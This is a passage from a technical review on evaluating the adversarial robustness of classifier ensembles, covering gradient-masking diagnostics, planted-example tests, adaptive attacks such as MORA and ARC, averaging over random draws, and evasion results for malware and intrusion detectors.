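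They recommend adding averaged gradients to the checklist, but concede that it could still miss some masking. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, finds that no single procedure yet covers deterministic, randomised, multimodal and agentic systems.

### Looking at the loss around an image

Gradient attacks work best when the loss changes smoothly. To see whether it does, an evaluator can plot the loss over a flat slice through the image,

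$$L(x+\alpha d_1+\beta d_2,\ y),$$

where *d*<sub>1</sub> points towards a known adversarial example and *d*<sub>2</sub> is a random direction at right angles to it. A bad plot is full of spikes, each of which can trap an attack.

Zhang and colleagues got such a plot for the multi-resolution ensemble. When they fixed its random draws, the surface became much smoother, though a significant local minimum remained. Averaging the loss over many draws smoothed the overall shape but left small spikes. Randomness therefore appeared to be a large part of the problem, suggesting that the attack should average over it.

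A plot shows only two directions out of thousands, and the first of them requires an adversarial example that the evaluator may not have. Pintor and colleagues offer a numerical version that needs neither. They draw 100 points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 from the image and compute the average relative change in the loss,

$$V(x)=\min\Big(\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\Big|\frac{L_0-L_i}{L_0}\Big|,\ 1\Big),$$

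where *L*<sub>0</sub> is the loss at the image and *L<sub>i</sub>* the loss at each nearby point. A value of 10% or more counts as a warning. They run this on ten images before the main attack, along with a check for gradients of exactly zero, so that nobody spends days on an attack that can't work.

The measure flagged a network with k-winners-take-all activations, which keep only the largest values in each layer and make the loss change abruptly between nearby inputs. The network's accuracy was 67% under the original attack. Averaging over 2,000 nearby points, taking more steps and keeping the best example found reduced it to 9%.

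Another check compares the computed gradient with the slope measured by changing the image slightly and recomputing the loss. *DRIFT* (2025) does this in ten random directions per image, with step lengths of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, and reports small mismatches. The check can expose a bug or a badly chosen approximation, but an attack that follows a correct gradient may still fail. In the three-member example above, the computed gradient would match the measured slope, but the attack would still concentrate on the wrong member.

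### Replacing the combination rule

If the combination rule is hiding the gradients, replacing it should help the attack. To test this, the evaluator keeps every member's weights, replaces the rule with an average of the members' logits, attacks this altered ensemble, and then runs the resulting images through the original. If these images fool the original ensemble more often than a direct attack does, that is evidence that the rule hides the gradients.

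The multi-resolution ensemble combines its layers' scores using a rule called CrossMax. The rule subtracts each layer's highest score from all that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers, and finally takes the third-highest remaining score for each class. Much of what the layers compute never reaches the output, so the gradient carries little information about it. Zhang and colleagues measured 54.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a direct PGD attack. Adversarial images made against a version that used a plain mean instead of CrossMax reduced the real ensemble's accuracy to 32.6%. On CIFAR-100, the same change of attack reduced accuracy from 34.6% to 22.2%.

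The transfer back to the real ensemble is essential because low accuracy for the altered version alone could mean that CrossMax provides real robustness and the mean does not. If the same images also fool the ensemble with CrossMax in place, they are adversarial examples that the direct attack should have found.

A failed transfer is harder to interpret. The two combination rules may differ so much that adversarial examples made against one don't fool the other, or the gradient masking may occur inside the member models, where changing the rule doesn't remove it.

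### Planting an adversarial example

All the tests so far look for symptoms. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, propose a direct test of the attack, in which they alter the model so that an adversarial example definitely exists and see whether the attack finds it. For each test image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw random points well inside the perturbation budget, typically 999 of them, and usually a single point on its edge.
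2. Run the original image and all these points through every layer of the network except the last.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, one for the original and the inner points and the other for the point on the edge. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on the new classifier.

The point on the edge is within the budget and has a different label from the original image, so an attack that finds no adversarial example has failed. Zimmermann and colleagues rescale the new layer's weights so that its logits cover the same range as before, because the new layer could otherwise remove a saturation problem. An attack passes their test if it succeeds on at least 95% of images.

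They also run a random search with a similar number of tries, to check that the test isn't too easy. The difficulty depends on how close the new decision boundary is to the planted point. They advise starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time. If no version gives that result, or if random search does about as well, the attack fails the test.

The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed the test. In one of them, the attack found the planted example only 4% of the time, and its code had left batch normalisation in training mode. After this was fixed and the number of attack steps was raised from 20 to 75, the attack found the planted example for every image, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%. The original attack on the multi-resolution ensemble found the planted example for only 60% of images.

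Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the single output layer of an ensemble based on error-correcting codes with a newly trained set of two-class output layers. The same idea should work for most ensembles if the evaluator retrains each member's last layer and keeps the combination rule.

One of the two faulty evaluations that passed involved EMPIR, an ensemble of networks that compute at different levels of numerical precision. The evaluation gave a working attack the ensemble's predicted label instead of the true one, so when the ensemble had already misclassified an image, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The test could not reveal this error because the constructed classifier gets every clean image right, so its predictions always match the true labels. In the other case, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy to be informative.

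An attack's successes are still valid if it fails the test. Four of the later attacks that sharply reduced a defence's accuracy scored below 95% on the test. Their adversarial examples were real, but a stronger attack could probably have found more.

### The error-correcting-codes ensemble

A single graph would have been enough to cast doubt on the defence that Verma and Swami proposed in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*. In the best-performing version, each class had a codeword of 16 zeros and ones, and four networks predicted four digits each. Any two codewords differ in about half their positions, so an attacker would seem to need to cause several separate errors at once.

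Verma and Swami plotted accuracy against the perturbation budget, and it was still nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5. They took the falling curve as "crucial evidence that our approach has genuine robustness" and does not depend on gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same graph. With ten classes of roughly equal size, the grey-image argument limits true accuracy at 0.5 to about 10%, so the attack must have missed many adversarial examples.

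The cause was the unstable chain of sigmoid, logarithms and softmax described earlier. Each of these operations can lose information when its input is extreme. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, the sigmoid of any number above about 17 rounds to exactly 1, so its computed slope is zero.

Tramèr and colleagues attacked the members' raw outputs directly, using a margin (or hinge) loss, several targets and restarts. This reduced the ensemble's accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.031 from the reported 57% to below 5%.

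In *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes*, Zhang, Tondi and colleagues (2020) reached a similar result with a different method. They first adapted the Carlini-Wagner attack to the scores that measure how well the outputs match each codeword. They suspected these scores respond less to changes in the image than the raw outputs do, so they designed a second attack that skips the decoding step. It picks a target codeword and keeps pushing whichever raw output matches it least.

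With the most compute tested, the second attack produced the chosen wrong class for 98.6% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 92.6% for the adapted attack. On a traffic-sign dataset, the rates were 93.3% for the second attack and 42.3% for the adapted one. Both attacks search for small perturbations without a fixed limit, so these rates aren't directly comparable with accuracy at a limit of 0.031. The CIFAR-10 perturbations were still small, typically about 3/255 per pixel value.

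Later work on these codes handled gradients more carefully. *Integer Programming-based Error-Correcting Output Code Design for Robust Classification* (2020) uses the same differentiable class scores for both prediction and the attack, to avoid obfuscating the gradients. *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (2023) found that adversarial training worked particularly well when the perturbations were made against each two-class member separately rather than against the whole ensemble, possibly because a member's own gradient gives the training attack a clearer direction than the ensemble's combined gradient.

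## Building an adaptive attack on an ensemble

When the checks suggest that a converged attack is still missing adversarial examples, the evaluator has to write an attack for the particular ensemble. Most of the attacks that have worked on deterministic ensembles are PGD or a Carlini-Wagner attack with a different loss, and the hard part is deciding what the loss should measure. Ensembles that choose members at random need other tools.

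### Three combined defences that fell in 2017

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. They attacked three combinations, assuming the attacker knew exactly how each one worked.

Feature squeezing runs one network on three versions of an image: the original, a copy with fewer colour levels and a copy smoothed with a median filter. If the three sets of class probabilities differ too much, the system rejects the image. Its designers reported 99.74% detection accuracy against attacks that ignored the detector. To attack it, He et al. ran the network on the original and the smoothed copy in parallel and gave their gradients equal weight. Reducing the colour levels removes the gradient, so they used the copy with fewer levels only to check whether an image got past the detector.

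The "specialists+1" ensemble has two specialists for each class and one general classifier, for a total of 21 networks on the ten MNIST digits. Each specialist covers only some of the classes. The ensemble gives a label full confidence only if the generalist and every specialist that covers that class agree on it. The attack picks a wrong class and adds up the losses of all the networks that must agree on it.

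The third combination puts three separately published detectors in front of a classifier and rejects an image if any of them objects. He and colleagues turned this system into an ordinary classifier with one extra class, "adversarial". If *F<sub>i</sub>* is the classifier's logit for class *i* and *D* is the highest of the three detector scores, with a positive score meaning rejection, the extra class gets the logit

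$$F_{\text{adv}}(x)=\big(D(x)+1\big)\cdot\max_i F_i(x).$$

When the top logit is positive, the extra "adversarial" class has the highest logit exactly when a detector flags the input. An attack then only has to get the input classified as a wrong class other than "adversarial". The same construction should work for any ensemble that can abstain, provided its abstention rule has a usable gradient.

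He and colleagues used a Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that works, so their results are average ℓ2 distances instead of accuracies:

| Defence and data set | No defence | Strongest part alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing, MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing, CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Specialists+1, MNIST | 1.38 | not tested | 2.50 |
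| Three detectors, CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | not given | 0.18 |

The attacks on feature squeezing and specialists+1 succeeded on every image tested, in samples of at most 100. The combinations did force the attacks to make larger changes, though. On MNIST, feature squeezing more than tripled the distance needed, mostly because of the reduced colour levels. He et al. called the defences ineffective because the changes were still small to the eye. An evaluation at a fixed budget could make the defences look stronger, since an average distance of 0.601 is just above RobustBench's ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10.

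Surprisingly, one row of the table shows that on CIFAR-10 the combination was easier to fool than one of its parts. This is probably because the attack on reduced colour levels ignored the reduction when computing gradients and relied on chance to find an image that still fooled the model after the reduction. If so, the 0.945 is an overestimate. A distance found by an attack, like measured robust accuracy, is only an upper bound on the true value.

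The three detectors also shared weaknesses. Images made to fool the detector by Metzen and colleagues also fooled the other two 51% and 92% of the time. Images made to fool the weakest detector fooled the others only 18% and 21% of the time, so an attacker would do well to start with the strongest component.

### From reading the defence to choosing a loss

Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, most of which had already been tested against attacks that their developers called adaptive. They reduced the accuracy of all thirteen using existing techniques. For each defence, they read the paper and the code, wrote down guesses about why the original attack might have failed, and tested those guesses with the simplest attack that could work. They made an attack more complex only after a simple version had failed, because it is much easier to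 see why a simple attack fails.

Tramèr and colleagues first attack the whole defence, including every step that has a gradient. One of the thirteen defences they studied compressed each image before classifying it, and its developers had tested it only on adversarial examples made for the network without compression. When Tramèr and colleagues included the compression step in their attack, it typically had to change 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 for an undefended model.

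If that fails, it helps to find out which part of the defence determines its predictions. A classifier in the same study computed each class score from several terms, but only one varied much between classes. Its CIFAR-10 version also took its input from the internal features of an ordinary VGG network. An attack that changed an image until its VGG features matched those of a picture from another class succeeded every time, because the rest of the classifier then received the same input as it would for that other picture. An ensemble whose members share their early layers could have the same weakness, however much their later layers differ.

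Different ensembles in the study required different changes to the attack. A longer and more varied attack broke ADP, and an attack that bypassed the unstable output steps broke the error-correcting-codes ensemble.

The choice of loss matters most. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, even a perfect optimiser can end up at an image that the defence classifies correctly. This is an easy mistake to make with an ensemble that votes. Suppose three members choose between two classes, and an attack has produced two candidate images:

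| | Probability of the correct class, by member | Average | Cross-entropy of the average | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.45, 0.45, 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.46 | Wrong |
| Image B | 0.55, 0.55, 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.99 | Correct |

An attack that maximises the cross-entropy of the averaged probabilities prefers image B, although only image A fools the vote.

### EMPIR: a mismatched loss that worked anyway

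EMPIR is an ensemble whose members use different levels of numerical precision. Its CIFAR-10 version has three members, which decide by majority vote. One uses full precision, one uses 4-bit weights and 2-bit activations, and one uses 2 bits for both. Its developers reported 13.5% accuracy against 40 steps of PGD with a perturbation budget of 0.1.

The rounding in the low-precision members could have blocked the gradients, but the developers' code already contained an approximation for the backward pass. Tramèr and colleagues therefore tried the simplest loss they could think of, the cross-entropy of the three members' averaged probabilities, and ran 100 steps of PGD on it. They knew that this loss was inconsistent with voting, for the reason in the table above, but wanted to test it before spending time on a better one. The attack reduced accuracy to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031, less than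 a third of the budget in the original evaluation.

The mismatch does not weaken that result, because the images fooled the real majority vote. If the attack had failed, the mismatch would have mattered, because nobody could have told whether EMPIR was robust or the loss had steered the search to images like B.

If the simple loss had failed, a loss that matched the vote would have been the next thing to try. For a chosen wrong class *t*, let

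$$a_m(x)=z_{m,t}(x)-\max_{c\neq t}z_{m,c}(x),$$

which is positive when member *m* votes for *t*. Three members return *t* as soon as two of them vote for it, so the attacker can maximise the second-largest of the three values *a<sub>m</sub>* and repeat this for every wrong class. Fixing the target matters because two members that are wrong in different ways leave a three-way tie. The drawback of this loss is that its gradient comes from only one member at a time, and a step that wins over that member can lose another.

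### How MORA weights the members

MORA, the attack that Yu and colleagues published in 2022, targets several ensemble members at once and adjusts how much each one counts at each step. It works on ensembles that average logits, average probabilities or vote. Members' gradients can conflict and cancel out, and an ensemble can be wrong even when most of its members are right, so an attacker gains more by concentrating on the members that can change the ensemble's prediction.

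The method starts from the margin *d<sub>m</sub>*(*x*) of each member and the margin *D*(*x*) of the ensemble as a whole under its combination rule. In outline, a member's weight is the sensitivity of the ensemble's margin to that member's margin, unless the member is already wrong:

$$w_m=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\partial D}{\partial d_m} & \text{if } d_m>0\\[6pt] 0 & \text{if } d_m\le 0\end{cases}$$

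The attack then tries to lower the weighted sum of the margins.

These sensitivities depend on the combination rule. If the ensemble averages logits, all members start with about the same weight. If it averages probabilities, a very confident member has a sensitivity close to zero. A vote has no useful sensitivity, so MORA replaces each all-or-nothing vote with a smooth function of the member's scores.

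It also normalises the logits so that very confident members do not end up on the flat part of the softmax. For example, if a two-class ensemble averages the probabilities of three members with margins of 10, 6 and −1, an ordinary gradient attack would concentrate on the member at −1, which is already wrong.

MORA gives that member a weight of zero. Of the other two, the member with a margin of 6 would still have 54 times the weight of the member with a margin of 10. If normalisation divided all the logits by five (an illustrative factor), the margins would become 1.2 and 2, and the ratio would fall to 1.7. The attack would then put more weight on the member that is easier to fool without ignoring the other.

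It is sensible to attack the second member. If its margin falls from 6 to −2 on the original scale while the other margins stay the same, the three probabilities for the correct class are about 1.00, 0.12 and 0.27. Their average is 0.46, so the ensemble is wrong even though its most confident member is unchanged.

Each step of the attack goes roughly as follows:

1. Run the current image through every member and normalise the logits.
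2. Compute the members' margins and the ensemble's margin, using the softened rule if the ensemble votes.
3. Set the weights, with zero for members that are already wrong.
4. Compute the gradient of the weighted loss, change the image accordingly and project it back within the budget.
5. Check the new image on the real ensemble, with its real combination rule.

Because the weights change with the image, a member fooled at one step can recover at a later one and regain its weight.

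Ignoring members that are already wrong makes the most sense for a vote, where making a member more confident in its wrong answer doesn't change its vote. When an ensemble averages its members' outputs, that added confidence can still help the attacker, so an evaluator should also run an ordinary attack on the combined output.

### What MORA found

Yu and colleagues tested MORA on several of the ensembles trained for diversity. The clearest difference on CIFAR-10 was for GAL, the defence that penalises members for having similar gradients. With five members, averaged probabilities and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, robust accuracy was:

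| Evaluation of five-member GAL | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Claimed | 41.4% |
| PGD | 37.6% |
| AutoAttack | 23.9% |
| MORA, 500 steps | 17.5% |
| MORA, several target classes | 16.1% |

PGD barely lowered the claimed robust accuracy. AutoAttack, which most people would have accepted as a thorough test, still overstated robust accuracy by at least 7.8 points, so about a third of the images it counted as robust were not. The fairest comparison with AutoAttack is the multi-target version of MORA, because AutoAttack also targets several wrong classes in turn. Even without multiple targets, MORA lowered robust accuracy by more than six points beyond what AutoAttack achieved.

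ADP shows how much the combination rule can contribute to a robustness claim. Before MORA was applied, a three-member ADP ensemble had a claimed or reproduced accuracy of 29.1% with averaged probabilities but only 3.4% with averaged logits. By far the most likely explanation is that averaging probabilities kept attacks from finding adversarial examples. The gap alone doesn't prove this, but Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced a released ADP ensemble's accuracy to zero at the same budget.

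DVERGE, which trains members on one another's vulnerabilities, held up much better. With eight members, its accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 55.6% under the stronger attack, so the original evaluation was roughly right. An evaluator shouldn't assume that a stronger attack will make every diversity-trained ensemble's accuracy collapse, at least at this budget.

The budget of 0.01 is about a third of the usual 8/255, so the 55.6% for DVERGE is not comparable with figures from the RobustBench leaderboard, which uses the larger budget. Yu and colleagues found that most of the ensembles had robust accuracy at or near 0% at 0.02, which is still well below 8/255. On CIFAR-100 this already happened at 0.01. These defences mostly just slightly increased the perturbation needed for a successful attack, a real effect but a much smaller one than the accuracies at 0.01 suggest.

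MORA also converged much faster than the attacks it was compared with, in some cases by orders of magnitude, which saves a lot of compute when attacking an ensemble.

### Has anything surpassed MORA?

MORA has probably not been surpassed on ensembles that average or vote, since no later attack appears to have reported better results on the same models. However, in some rows of MORA's own results, A3 (Adaptive Auto Attack, a general-purpose attack from the same year) matched or slightly beat it. The absence of a successor is also weak evidence of MORA's strength, because later researchers have mostly had other aims.

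One of those aims is to fool every member at once. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization* (2023) treats each member as a separate goal in its TA-MOO attack and reports how often an example fools all of them. That is a stricter test than whether the ensemble's own label is wrong, and an attack can do better on one measure and worse on the other. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) had noted that an attack on an ensemble often leaves some members unfooled. This doesn't matter when measuring the ensemble's robust accuracy, because fooling the remaining members would use up budget unnecessarily.

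The TA-MOO paper's main result for ensembles is that adversarial training with its attack gave an ensemble 38.22% robust accuracy, 5.44 points more than adversarial training with PGD. But the test used PGD as the attack, and PGD missed adversarial examples on GAL, so the 38.22% may reflect PGD's weakness as much as the ensemble's robustness.

*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) introduces PMA, an attack on single networks that uses a margin computed from probabilities instead of logits. On the top-ranked CIFAR-10 defences, running 17 attacks together lowered measured robustness by less than one percentage point compared with running a single strong one, so the choice of attack now makes little difference for those models. The same can't be assumed for ensembles trained to have conflicting gradients, since the results of AutoAttack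 and MORA on GAL differ by 7.8 points.

Developers of new ensembles still often stop at the standard suite. *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) trains each member on adversarial examples made against the whole ensemble and adds a penalty aimed at the worst member. Its white-box results rely on AutoAttack, which it describes as the state of the art. Adversarial training makes masked gradients less likely than in GAL, so the error in the reported robustness may be small, but an attack that reweights the members would have been an easy way to check.

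MORA's formula also assumes that the combination rule's sensitivity to each member is informative, or that the rule can be softened until it is. The multi-resolution ensemble, which uses noisy inputs and the CrossMax rule, does not fit that assumption well. In the most prominent re-evaluation of an ensemble since 2022, Zhang and colleagues attacked it with standard techniques adapted to its design. Its CIFAR-10 accuracy at 8/255 fell from 62% to 11%.

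### Malware, intrusion and spam detectors

Many security products use ensembles, often of decision trees, which have no gradients but can still be attacked. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026) describes earlier work that treated evading a tree ensemble as an optimisation problem, looking for the smallest change that fools all the trees. That work found such ensembles about as easy to compromise as linear models.

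The broadest comparison is *CARE* (Zhang, Liu and Dong, 2024), a test platform with 15 attacks, 8 defences and 12 detectors. Its data cover network intrusions, Windows and Android malware, and spam links on Twitter. The attacks mostly change a list of features, such as network traffic statistics, rather than the underlying file or connection. A "remapping" step then resets features outside the attacker's control to their original values and recalculates those that depend on other features. For malware files, it allows changes only in unused gaps or in bytes added at the end.

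On the intrusion data, the share of adversarial examples that evaded each detector was as follows. ZOO estimates gradients from the detector's scores, HopSkipJump uses only its labels, and a dash marks detectors without gradients:

| Detector | PGD | ZOO | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single neural network | 99.5% | 2.3% | 76.6% |
| Single decision tree | – | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Ensemble of neural networks | 98.5% | 39.2% | 65.6% |
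| Ensemble of trees | – | 50.9% | 99.7% |
| Mixed ensemble | – | 49.8% | 96.6% |

HopSkipJump evaded both the single tree and the ensemble of trees almost every time, but a test with only ZOO would suggest that the ensemble is about twice as hard to evade. PGD evaded the single neural network in more than 99% of cases, but the same network looks nearly perfect under ZOO. Results can be compared within each column but not across columns, because HopSkipJump had an ℓ1 budget of 1 (a limit on the sum of all the changes) and the other two attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05.

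On the ensemble of neural networks, single-step FGSM succeeded 98.5% of the time, but multi-step BIM succeeded only 57.9% of the time. Zhang, Liu and Dong do not discuss this warning sign. Either BIM's settings were poor or the ensemble's gradients were misleading, so the lower success rates in that row are unreliable evidence of robustness.

"Adaptive" has a narrower meaning in CARE than it does for Tramèr and colleagues. The adaptive attacker takes perturbations from several existing attacks and adds them together with weights,

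$$\delta=\sum_i w_i\,\delta_i,$$

and an automatic search called Bayesian optimisation tunes the weights against the detector. In one run on the intrusion data, the best mixture came up on the 19th try. It combined JSMA, an attack that changes a few influential features, with ZOO in a ratio of 7 to 3, and succeeded 99.5% of the time. Across the data sets tested, the tuned mixtures evaded all three kinds of ensemble more than half the time. Nobody had to study the defence or write a new loss, so the method is easy to apply, but it can only recombine what the existing attacks find.

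The adaptive attack's limits show in the test of CARE's own defence, which trains a detector on examples from several attacks and tunes how much each attack counts. On the intrusion data, this detector resisted 98.19% of the adaptive attack's examples, compared with 4.91% for a detector trained on all the attacks equally and 3.88% for one trained on the strongest attack for each input. Each detector resisted exactly the same percentage of examples from JSMA alone. In all twelve comparisons, covering three training methods and four data sets, the adaptive attack did exactly as well as the best single attack, so tuning its weights added nothing beyond picking that attack.

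The 98.19% result therefore shows that training on a set of attacks can protect against that same set, including the one the other training methods missed. It is poor evidence that the detector would withstand an attacker who writes a new loss for it. A fair next test would use an attack left out of training.

Zhang, Liu and Dong acknowledge two limits that apply to security data more generally. Some detectors compute their features in such complicated ways that an attack on the features can't fully represent an attack on the real traffic or file. And a norm gives equal changes to different features the same weight, although an attacker may find one trivial and another nearly impossible. They also ran attacks on real Windows programs. The strongest reduced the detection rate of MalConv, a single neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, from 84.5% to 29.5%. They did not repeat that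 test on an ensemble, so the evidence that ensembles fail against working malware is still indirect.

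## Testing ensembles that make random choices

A randomised ensemble picks one member at random for each prediction, so the same image can get different labels on different tries. This changes what counts as a successful attack. The random choice also makes gradients noisy. The standard remedy is to average over the random choices, but this can still lead an attack to a poor perturbation.

### Expected accuracy and unlucky draws

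If the ensemble picks member *m* with probability α<sub>m</sub>, its robust accuracy is an expected value over the possible draws:

$$A_{\text{exp}}(\varepsilon)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_{m=1}^{M}\alpha_m\,\mathbf{1}[f_m(x_i+\delta)=y_i]$$

The attacker chooses one perturbation per image, knowing each member's probability of being selected but not which member will answer. With two equally likely members, a perturbation that fools only one of them reduces expected accuracy on that image to 50%, and the attacker must fool both to reduce it to 0%.

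An attacker who knew the draw in advance could attack the chosen member directly. Expected accuracy would then be the weighted average of the members' own robust accuracies. An attacker who doesn't know the draw can't do better, so this average is a lower bound on the true expected accuracy.

If the ensemble has only a few members, the evaluator can measure the result without sampling. The evaluator runs every member on the altered image and adds up the probabilities of choosing those that are still right.

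Sampling the ensemble's answers and counting an image as lost after any wrong one can make the ensemble look much less robust than it is. Suppose the ensemble picks one of ten equally likely members for each query, and a perturbation fools one of them. Expected accuracy on that image is 90%, but the chance of 50 correct answers in a row is 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5%. Ordinary attack code can make this mistake unnoticed, because it checks the label after every step and stops at the first error. That is good practice on a deterministic model, but on a randomised one each step gives the attack another chance to succeed by luck.

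The opposite rule, which counts an attack as successful only if the model is wrong every time, is misleading too. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* also used this rule for some defences, requiring ten errors out of ten. That was reasonable there because accuracy fell to almost nothing even under a rule that favoured the defence. But if an attack fools one of two equally likely members, the model will be wrong ten times in a row only 0.1% of the time, so the image would nearly always count as robust.

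Some real attackers can keep trying. A spammer can send the same message a thousand times and needs only one to get through. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) treat this as a separate threat model in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. If a model classifies an input correctly with probability *p*, it classifies it correctly on all of *N* independent attempts with probability *p<sup>N</sup>*, whereas repeating an input doesn't help an attacker against a deterministic model. They tested this on randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the image. Fixing the noise made the defence more robust to repeated attempts, even at the 100 copies per prediction that its designers had used. An evaluation can also report robustness to repeated attempts, but it should state *N* and report the figure separately from expected accuracy.

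### Averaging gradients over the draws

Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with noisy gradients. Write *r* for the model's random choices. The gradient of the expected loss equals the expected gradient, so an attack can estimate it from *K* fresh draws at each step:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r[L(x,y;r)]=\mathbb{E}_r[\nabla_x L(x,y;r)]\approx\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x L(x,y;r_k)$$

The noise in the estimate shrinks with the square root of *K*, so halving it takes four times as many draws. Often a few draws are enough. Athalye and colleagues used ten per step against a defence that randomly switches off parts of a network, and reduced its accuracy to zero at a budget of 0.031. EOT also reduced to zero the reported 32.8% accuracy of a defence that randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. EOT works by sampling the roughly 12,500 combinations of size and position.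 The defence's developers had tested it against a small set of fixed patterns and said that attacking all the possible ones was computationally impossible.

For a randomised ensemble, the evaluator can usually skip the sampling and compute the sum exactly:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}[L]=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\alpha_m\,\nabla_x L_m(x,y)$$

Computing the gradient over all members takes one forward and one backward pass per member. AutoAttack's "rand" version, designed for randomised models, instead draws 20 gradient samples per step. On a three-member ensemble, this takes nearly seven times the compute and gives a less accurate gradient. Sampling is necessary when the randomness has too many possible values to enumerate, as with noise added to every pixel.

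Averaging over too few random draws can make a defence look much more robust than it is. DiffPure adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, which is meant to remove any adversarial perturbation too. Lucas and colleagues attacked it with the Auto-PGD part of AutoAttack. Robust accuracy was 67% when DiffPure always added the same noise, 83% when it alternated between two noise patterns and 88% when the noise was fully random. They conclude that most of the robustness comes from the denoising, not the randomness. The 21-point gap between fixed and fully random noise could easily be due to a weak attack, because later evaluations with better gradients found much lower robustness. *ADBM* (2024) computed exact gradients through the whole diffusion process, averaged over many draws and ran more steps, which cut the reported robustness from 71.29% to 45.83%. *Towards Understanding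 the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also combined exact gradients with EOT, and got 55.96% where DiffPure's developers had claimed 70.64%. It also reports that AutoAttack's rand version was sometimes weaker than the standard version on such defences, so choosing the version labelled for randomised models doesn't guarantee a stronger attack.

### Two classifiers that defeat the average

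Even an exact average can fail, because a high expected loss does not guarantee a low expected accuracy. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved this for linear classifiers, and an example with two classifiers is enough to show why.

Suppose the input has two coordinates and the ensemble picks with equal probability between two classifiers, one with weights (1, 0) and the other with weights (0, 1). Each classifier answers correctly when its score is positive. Both scores start at 0.9, and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 1. By symmetry, the gradient of the average loss has equal components, so an attack that follows it moves the input by (−0.71, −0.71). This lowers both scores to 0.19, and both classifiers still answer correctly. A move of (−1, 0) uses the whole budget on the first classifier and lowers its score to −0.1, so the ensemble answers wrongly half the time.

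| Perturbation | Scores | Average cross-entropy loss | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 and 0.90 | 0.34 | 100% |
| (−0.71, −0.71) | 0.19 and 0.19 | 0.60 | 100% |
| (−1, 0) | −0.10 and 0.90 | 0.54 | 50% |

Fooling both classifiers would take a perturbation of length 1.27, so the true expected accuracy is 50%. But the average-loss attack gives an estimate of 100%. More steps can't correct the estimate, because the attack has already reached the highest average loss available.

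Having the attack average probabilities or logits instead doesn't help here either. The correct class has an average probability of 0.55 at the first perturbed point and 0.59 at the second, so an attack on averaged probabilities also selects the first point, which is harmless. An attack on averaged logits selects the same point.

Dbouk and Shanbhag's explanation is that the averaged gradient belongs to an "auxiliary" classifier, a blend of the members that may not resemble any of them. The attack moves towards the blend's decision boundary, although the ensemble never uses the blend to make predictions. If the members' gradients cancel out, as they can in GAL and TRS, the attack may not move at all.

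### How ARC works

Dbouk and Shanbhag's alternative is ARC, short for "attacking randomized ensembles of classifiers". It considers one member at a time and judges each move by the ensemble's actual expected accuracy instead of a loss. On deep networks, it goes as follows:

1. Put the members in order of probability, most likely first, and start from the original image.
2. For the current member, approximate the decision boundaries by flat surfaces, as FAB does. Find the nearest one, its distance ζ and the direction *g* that reaches it fastest.
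3. Add a move in direction *g* to whatever small move the earlier members have contributed in this round, and rescale the total to the step size.
4. Project the result back into the budget and run every member on it. Keep the new move only if expected accuracy has not risen.
5. Do the same for the remaining members, then start the next round from the new image.

The delicate part is how much weight β to give the new direction in step 3. Too little and the current member stays unfooled, because the earlier moves use up the available length. For linear classifiers ARC needs only one round, with a step as long as the whole budget. If the boundary is within reach, the weight is

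$$\beta=\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon-\zeta}\left|\frac{y\,w^{\top}\delta}{\|w\|_q}+\zeta\right|+\rho,$$

where *w* holds the member's weights, *y* is the label (1 or −1), δ is the perturbation so far and ρ is a small constant, 0.05ε in their code. The norm ‖·‖<sub>q</sub> is ℓ2 for an ℓ2 budget and ℓ1 for an ℓ∞ budget. This β is always large enough to fool the current member.

In the two-classifier example, ARC first tries (−1, 0), which fools the first classifier and lowers expected accuracy to 50%. For the second classifier, ζ is 0.9 and β is 9.05. Rescaling then gives (−0.11, −0.99), which fools the second classifier but no longer fools the first. Expected accuracy therefore stays at 50%, which is the correct value.

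For linear classifiers, ARC is guaranteed to find a permitted perturbation that lowers expected accuracy if one exists and every member is right on the clean input. It may not find the worst one. If the budget in the example is raised to 1.3, a move of (−0.92, −0.92) fools both classifiers. The average-loss attack finds this move, but one-round ARC ends at about (−0.52, −1.19), which fools only the second classifier and gives an expected accuracy of 50% instead of the true worst case of 0%. An evaluator should therefore run both attacks and keep the lower expected accuracy for each image.

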